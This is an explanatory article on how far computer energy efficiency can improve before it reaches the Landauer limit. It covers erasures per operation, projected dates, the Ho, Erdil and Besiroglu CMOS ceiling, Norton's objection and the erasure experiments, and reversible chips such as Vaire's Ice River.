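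Wikipedia's editors later replaced 2048 with "around 2080", starting from the most efficient supercomputer of 2022 and using a doubling time of 2.6 years. They didn't state how many bits they assumed each operation erases, but the number can be calculated from the date. The 58 years from 2022 to 2080 contain 22.3 doublings, a factor of about 5.2 million, so the starting point must have been 6.7 × 10¹³ erasures per joule. The efficiency record was about 39 billion FLOP per joule in early May 2022 and about 63 billion by the end of that month, so each operation would have to erase between 1,100 and 1,700 bits. Because the date is rounded, the true assumption could be several times smaller or larger. With one erasure per operation, the trend would reach the limit in about 2107.

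The editors have since withdrawn the 2080 date as well. The article now says only that the trend would take several more decades to reach the limit, and that the date depends on how many bits each operation erases.

### How many bits an operation erases

In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) lists the efficiency of recent computers beside the Landauer limit but warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, because one floating-point operation involves many bit operations. One bit erasure per operation is a convenient extreme. An ordinary chip would erase more than that even if its arithmetic used no energy, because writing a 16-bit result into a register overwrites the 16 bits already there.

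Counting logic gates gives a more realistic figure. A number in the standard 16-bit floating-point format has 11 significant binary digits. A circuit that multiplies two such numbers by the schoolbook method needs 121 AND gates to multiply the individual digits and about 110 adders to sum the results. Each adder takes about five gates, so the total is about 670 gates. The next calculation overwrites each gate's output bit, so one multiplication erases several hundred bits. Rounding, handling the exponents and passing numbers between registers erase more. A thousand erasures per operation is therefore a reasonable round figure for a conventional 16-bit chip, although the true number could be several times higher or lower depending on the circuit.

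Lower precision raises a chip's FLOP per joule more than it moves the chip toward the limit. The number of gates in a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so an operation on shorter numbers also erases fewer bits. A projection that assumes a fixed number of erasures per operation therefore needs a growth rate measured at constant precision, not the doubling every 1.3 years that Zheng and colleagues found for AI chips at their lowest precision.

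### Dates for a current type of chip

The general formula is:

years = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ (current efficiency × erasures per operation))

At room temperature, the Landauer limit is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, is rated at about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the chip performs 1.4 × 10¹⁵ erasures per joule, and the limit is 250,000 times higher, or 17.9 doublings away. If efficiency doubles every two years, the trend would reach the limit 36 years after the chip's release, in 2058. If each operation erases only one bit, the limit is 27.9 doublings away.

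| Doubling time (years) | Date with 1 erasure per operation | Date with 1,000 erasures per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 2066 | 2050 |
| 2 | 2078 | 2058 |
| 2.6 | 2095 | 2069 |

The date depends most on the doubling time, because the time needed to reach the limit is proportional to it. Changing the doubling time from 1.57 to 2.6 years delays the limit by 29 years in the first column and 19 in the second. A thousandfold change in the number of erasures per operation moves the date by 16 to 26 years, but the real uncertainty in that number is smaller, because no conventional chip gets by with one erasure per operation. A tenfold error in it adds or removes only 3.3 doublings, or five to nine years.

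The dates barely depend on the choice of chip or the exact temperature. If the calculation starts from Nvidia's 2024 B200, with the efficiency that Zheng and colleagues calculated for it, each date changes by a year or less. Using 20 °C instead of 300 kelvin moves the dates by about a month.

The top row uses Koomey's original rate, which recent hardware doesn't match. The middle row's rate is close to those measured for AI chips at 16 bits, and the bottom row uses Koomey's rate for computers after 2000. With 1,000 erasures per operation, the middle and bottom rows give 2058 and 2069, one to two decades later than the date usually quoted.

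Those dates assume that the doubling time stays constant while efficiency grows by another factor of 250,000, but it has already lengthened once. If the doubling time started at two years and rose to four halfway through the remaining doublings, the trend would reach the limit in 2076 instead of 2058.

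## Physical models of where conventional chips would stop

Conventional chips would stop improving long before they reached the Landauer limit. Nearly all of them use a transistor technology called CMOS, and both the transistors and the wires between them need far more energy than the limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100. If efficiency kept doubling at the recent rate, chips would reach that level between 2037 and 2042, more than twenty years before the trend would reach the Landauer limit.

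### Reliability and wiring

A transistor holds a bit with an energy barrier, and the chance that heat carries the bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. For a barrier of kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, that chance is one half, so the chip would lose the bit almost at once. Each additional kT of barrier height makes an error 2.7 times rarer. Conventional chips turn most of this energy into heat whenever a transistor switches. Ho and colleagues collected estimates of the least energy a reliable switch needs, which range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about 10 to 200 times the Landauer limit. Feynman's figure of 80 kT falls within that range.

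Wires use energy that the Landauer limit doesn't include. A signal must charge the wire it travels along, and a centimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads however small the transistors are. Wires have therefore taken a growing share of the energy as transistors have shrunk. Sending one bit across a chip now takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while a 16-bit operation takes about 150.

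### The model of Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu

The model adds the two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range. For the number of switches, they started from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers and needs 368 transistors by their count. They reduced this to 300 to allow for a tighter design. For the lower end of the range, they assumed that as few as 10% of the transistors switch in any one operation, which gives 30. For the upper end, they assumed that nearly all 300 switch and that control circuitry multiplies the number by ten, which gives 3,000.

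They calculated that the H100's wires would have to be about 240 nanometres long per switching transistor to account for the chip's entire 700 watts. That length is five times the spacing between transistor gates in a current manufacturing process. They applied the same factor of five to possible future spacings of 2.5 to 38 nanometres.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
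| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

They combined the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew a random value for each quantity and calculated the resulting energy. The draws were uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 30 and 300 switches was as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. Some quantities may rise and fall together, but nobody knows how strongly, so the simulation also randomly varied the correlation between them.

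The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules per operation. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way. Switching and wiring would each cost about 0.05 femtojoules, or 0.1 in total, if every quantity were at the geometric midpoint of its range. The simulated mean is twice that total because a high value for either cost dominates the sum.

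To compare this ceiling with the H100's 16-bit rating, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, as the number of gates in a simple multiplier does. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the ceiling becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. That is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹², or 7.7 doublings. From the chip's release in 2022, the trend would reach the ceiling in 2037 at two years per doubling and in 2042 at 2.6 years. Allowing for the factor of five either way, the ceiling is between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's rating, and the trend would reach it between 2033 and 2048.

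If a 16-bit operation erases 1,000 bits, this ceiling is still about 1,200 times below the efficiency that the Landauer limit would allow.

### The weakest assumptions

Most of the projected gain has to come from wires and voltage. At the midpoints of the ranges, the capacitance per metre of wire is a third of today's, the wires are a fifth as long, and the voltage is about 0.25 volts instead of 0.7. None of these values is close to being reached. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007, and better insulating materials could reduce it at most fourfold.

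The industry road map that Ho and colleagues used for the cautious ends of their ranges projected much less progress by 2037, with a gate spacing of 38 nanometres, a supply voltage of 0.6 volts and no reduction in capacitance. With those values and 300 switches per operation, their formula gives an efficiency only about 11 times the H100's. Reaching the ceiling by 2037 would therefore take much faster progress than the industry expected in 2022.

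Voltage is especially important because the formula squares it. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but Ho and colleagues considered this unrealistic for complex circuits. Studies of real circuits put the most efficient voltage near 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages the increase in leakage energy exceeds the reduction in switching energy. Another estimate of the practical minimum is 0.5 volts. If that is right and the other quantities stay at their midpoints, the ceiling falls by a factor of 2.6.

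The 16-bit ceiling is probably too low because it assumes that the energy per operation grows with the square of a number's length in bits. That assumption suits multipliers, but the energy needed to move a number grows only in proportion to its length, and on actual AI chips each halving of the length has roughly doubled the operations per joule. If a 16-bit operation uses four times as much energy as a 4-bit one, instead of 16 times, the ceiling is about 840 times the H100's efficiency, which is two doublings higher.

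This uncertainty also affects estimates of how much newer chips can improve. Nvidia's 2024 B200 performs about 2.3 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, and the 16-bit ceiling is about 130 times that. At 4 bits, the chip performs about four times as many operations per joule, and the 4-bit ceiling is about 520 times its 4-bit efficiency. If 16-bit efficiency has kept doubling every 2 to 2.6 years since 2024, AI chips released in 2026 can still improve by a factor of 65 to 75 at 16 bits. For 64-bit arithmetic, the squared rule puts the ceiling at 1.8 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 210 times the rating of the LX2, the 2026 processor in the LineShine supercomputer.

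The central estimate doesn't rely on reducing overhead. Ho and colleagues calculated that the H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, and guessed that at least a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic. Scaling that third to 4-bit arithmetic, with 10% of the transistors switching at a time, gives about 300 switches per operation, the midpoint of their range.

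Memory is a more serious gap in the model, which mainly covers the wires inside the arithmetic unit. Reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, as much energy as 23,500 4-bit operations would use at the efficiency ceiling. Unless memory improves, a chip could approach the ceiling only on work that reuses each number a great many times.

### The 100-femtojoule floor

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), a review of chips modelled on the brain, gives a much lower ceiling on efficiency. It puts the "CMOS energy floor" at around 100 femtojoules per operation, citing Ho and colleagues and an older article. If the floor applied to 16-bit operations, the B200, at 440 femtojoules, would be about two doublings away, and progress would end around 2030.

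The model doesn't support this figure. Its central estimate is 0.21 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits. The review doesn't specify a precision, but its supposed floor is 470 times too high for 4 bits and 29 times too high for 16. The review's own table also lists Intel's Loihi 2 at 15 trillion operations per joule, or 67 femtojoules each, which is below that floor. Loihi 2 is a digital CMOS chip, although its operations aren't equivalent to those of an ordinary processor. One hundred femtojoules is closer to the energy an operation uses today than to a physical minimum.

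### Norton's objection and the erasure experiments

In *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that the true minimum is higher than the Landauer limit. The usual theory assumes that a process can run with almost no loss if it stays close to equilibrium. Norton objects that at the scale of molecules, heat jostles such a process back and forth, so it is as likely to be at the beginning as at the end.

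Driving a step forward requires an increase in entropy, ΔS, and the odds that the step finishes rather than falling back to the start are e^(ΔS/k). Odds of just 20 to 1 require an entropy increase of 3k, which corresponds to 3kT of heat, over four times the Landauer limit. Every step requires this increase, whether or not it erases anything. The heat is trivial for large objects, since 25 kT gives odds of 70 billion to 1 and is only the thermal energy of about ten oxygen atoms.

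Norton's argument changes little for conventional chips. By his formula, odds of 10²⁸ to 1 require dissipating about 64 kT, which is within the model's range of 7 to 240 kT for a switch. The argument matters much more for reversible computing, which depends on steps that dissipate less than kT ln 2.

In an experiment described in *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) stored a bit as the position of a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two energy wells. As they erased the bit more and more slowly, the average heat released settled at the Landauer limit.

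Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, added a control in which nothing was erased. They tracked a 200-nanometre bead in water with a camera and used electric fields to push it as if it were in a double well with a barrier of 13 kT. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells so that the bead ended up on the right, raised the barrier again and removed the tilt. Extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, in line with the predicted 0.69. In the control, they left out the tilt, so the bead ended up on either side at random, and the work fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Faster erasure required more work, about 2.1 kT when it lasted 15 seconds.

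In *Some Like It Hot* (2019), Jordan and Manikandan cited experiments of this kind against Norton. Norton replied that the fields and circuits pushing the particle also fluctuate, and that suppressing those fluctuations creates entropy. Jun and colleagues deliberately excluded the camera, computer and lighting from their figures. The experiments therefore confirm Landauer's value for the bit itself but don't test Norton's claim about the equipment that drives it.

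In *Shakin' All Over*, Myrvold (2020) proved Landauer's principle with fluctuations included and argued that a slow enough process can come as close to reversible as one likes. In *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"*, Myrvold and Norton (2023) agreed that their results are compatible, because Norton counts the entropy created by the driving equipment and Myrvold leaves it out.

A computer might be able to spread that energy loss over many gates, because Norton's formula assigns it to each step and a single clock signal can drive millions of gates at once. If one tick counts as one step, even 100 kT per tick is negligible per gate. *Too Good to be True* (Norton, 2025) makes a related point about the Brownian computer, a theoretical design that keeps its losses down by turning the whole computation into one long step. Nobody has shown that a shared clock would work this way for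 gates the size of molecules.

Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that switches at −269 °C using an estimated five times the Landauer limit. The limit is about 72 times lower at that temperature than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 71 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which cancels the advantage exactly. Real refrigerators need more work. Cooling therefore can't reduce a computer's total energy use below the room-temperature limit, although it may allow devices that come closer to that limit than CMOS can.

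### Reversible computing

Reversible computing avoids the limit by not erasing information. A reversible AND gate, for example, outputs its inputs along with the result. Intermediate results accumulate, so the machine copies the answer and then runs the calculation backwards to clear them. Charles Bennett of IBM writes in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a suitable mechanism can in principle carry out any reversible operation without a net increase in entropy, a claim Norton disputes.

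The circuits also have to recover their electrical energy. When a chip connects a capacitance abruptly to its supply, half the energy drawn turns into heat, and the other half turns into heat when the capacitance discharges. Raising the voltage gradually reduces the loss, which is roughly inversely proportional to the time taken. A resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, can raise the voltage gradually and take the charge back afterwards.

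Reversible chips run more slowly and need extra circuitry. Halving the clock rate halves the energy per operation, and because the chip also does half as many operations per second, its power falls to a quarter. Two such chips can do the work of one full-speed chip for half the power, as Hannah Earley, technology chief of the British company Vaire, explained to FirstPrinciples. The gates that preserve inputs and the steps that run backwards add further hardware and time.

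At 2023 prices, this would have cost far more than it saved. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, so a buyer would spend another $30,000 on a second chip to save $1,500. Slow reversible chips are worth buying only if hardware becomes much cheaper relative to electricity, or if a site can't get more power at any price.

Vaire has built a working test chip, Ice River. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that the company expected its technology to halve the electricity used by many computations, though nobody had independently verified this. In tests that August, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of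 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for an array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. The adder's factor matches the 30% saving. The capacitor array's factor is closer to the expected halving, but the array doesn't compute anything.

A factor of 1.41 is half a doubling, and conventional chips gain about that much in a year or so. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic simple and concentrated on the resonator, and that its second chip would aim for competitive speed, power and size. In 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept rather than a commercial product.
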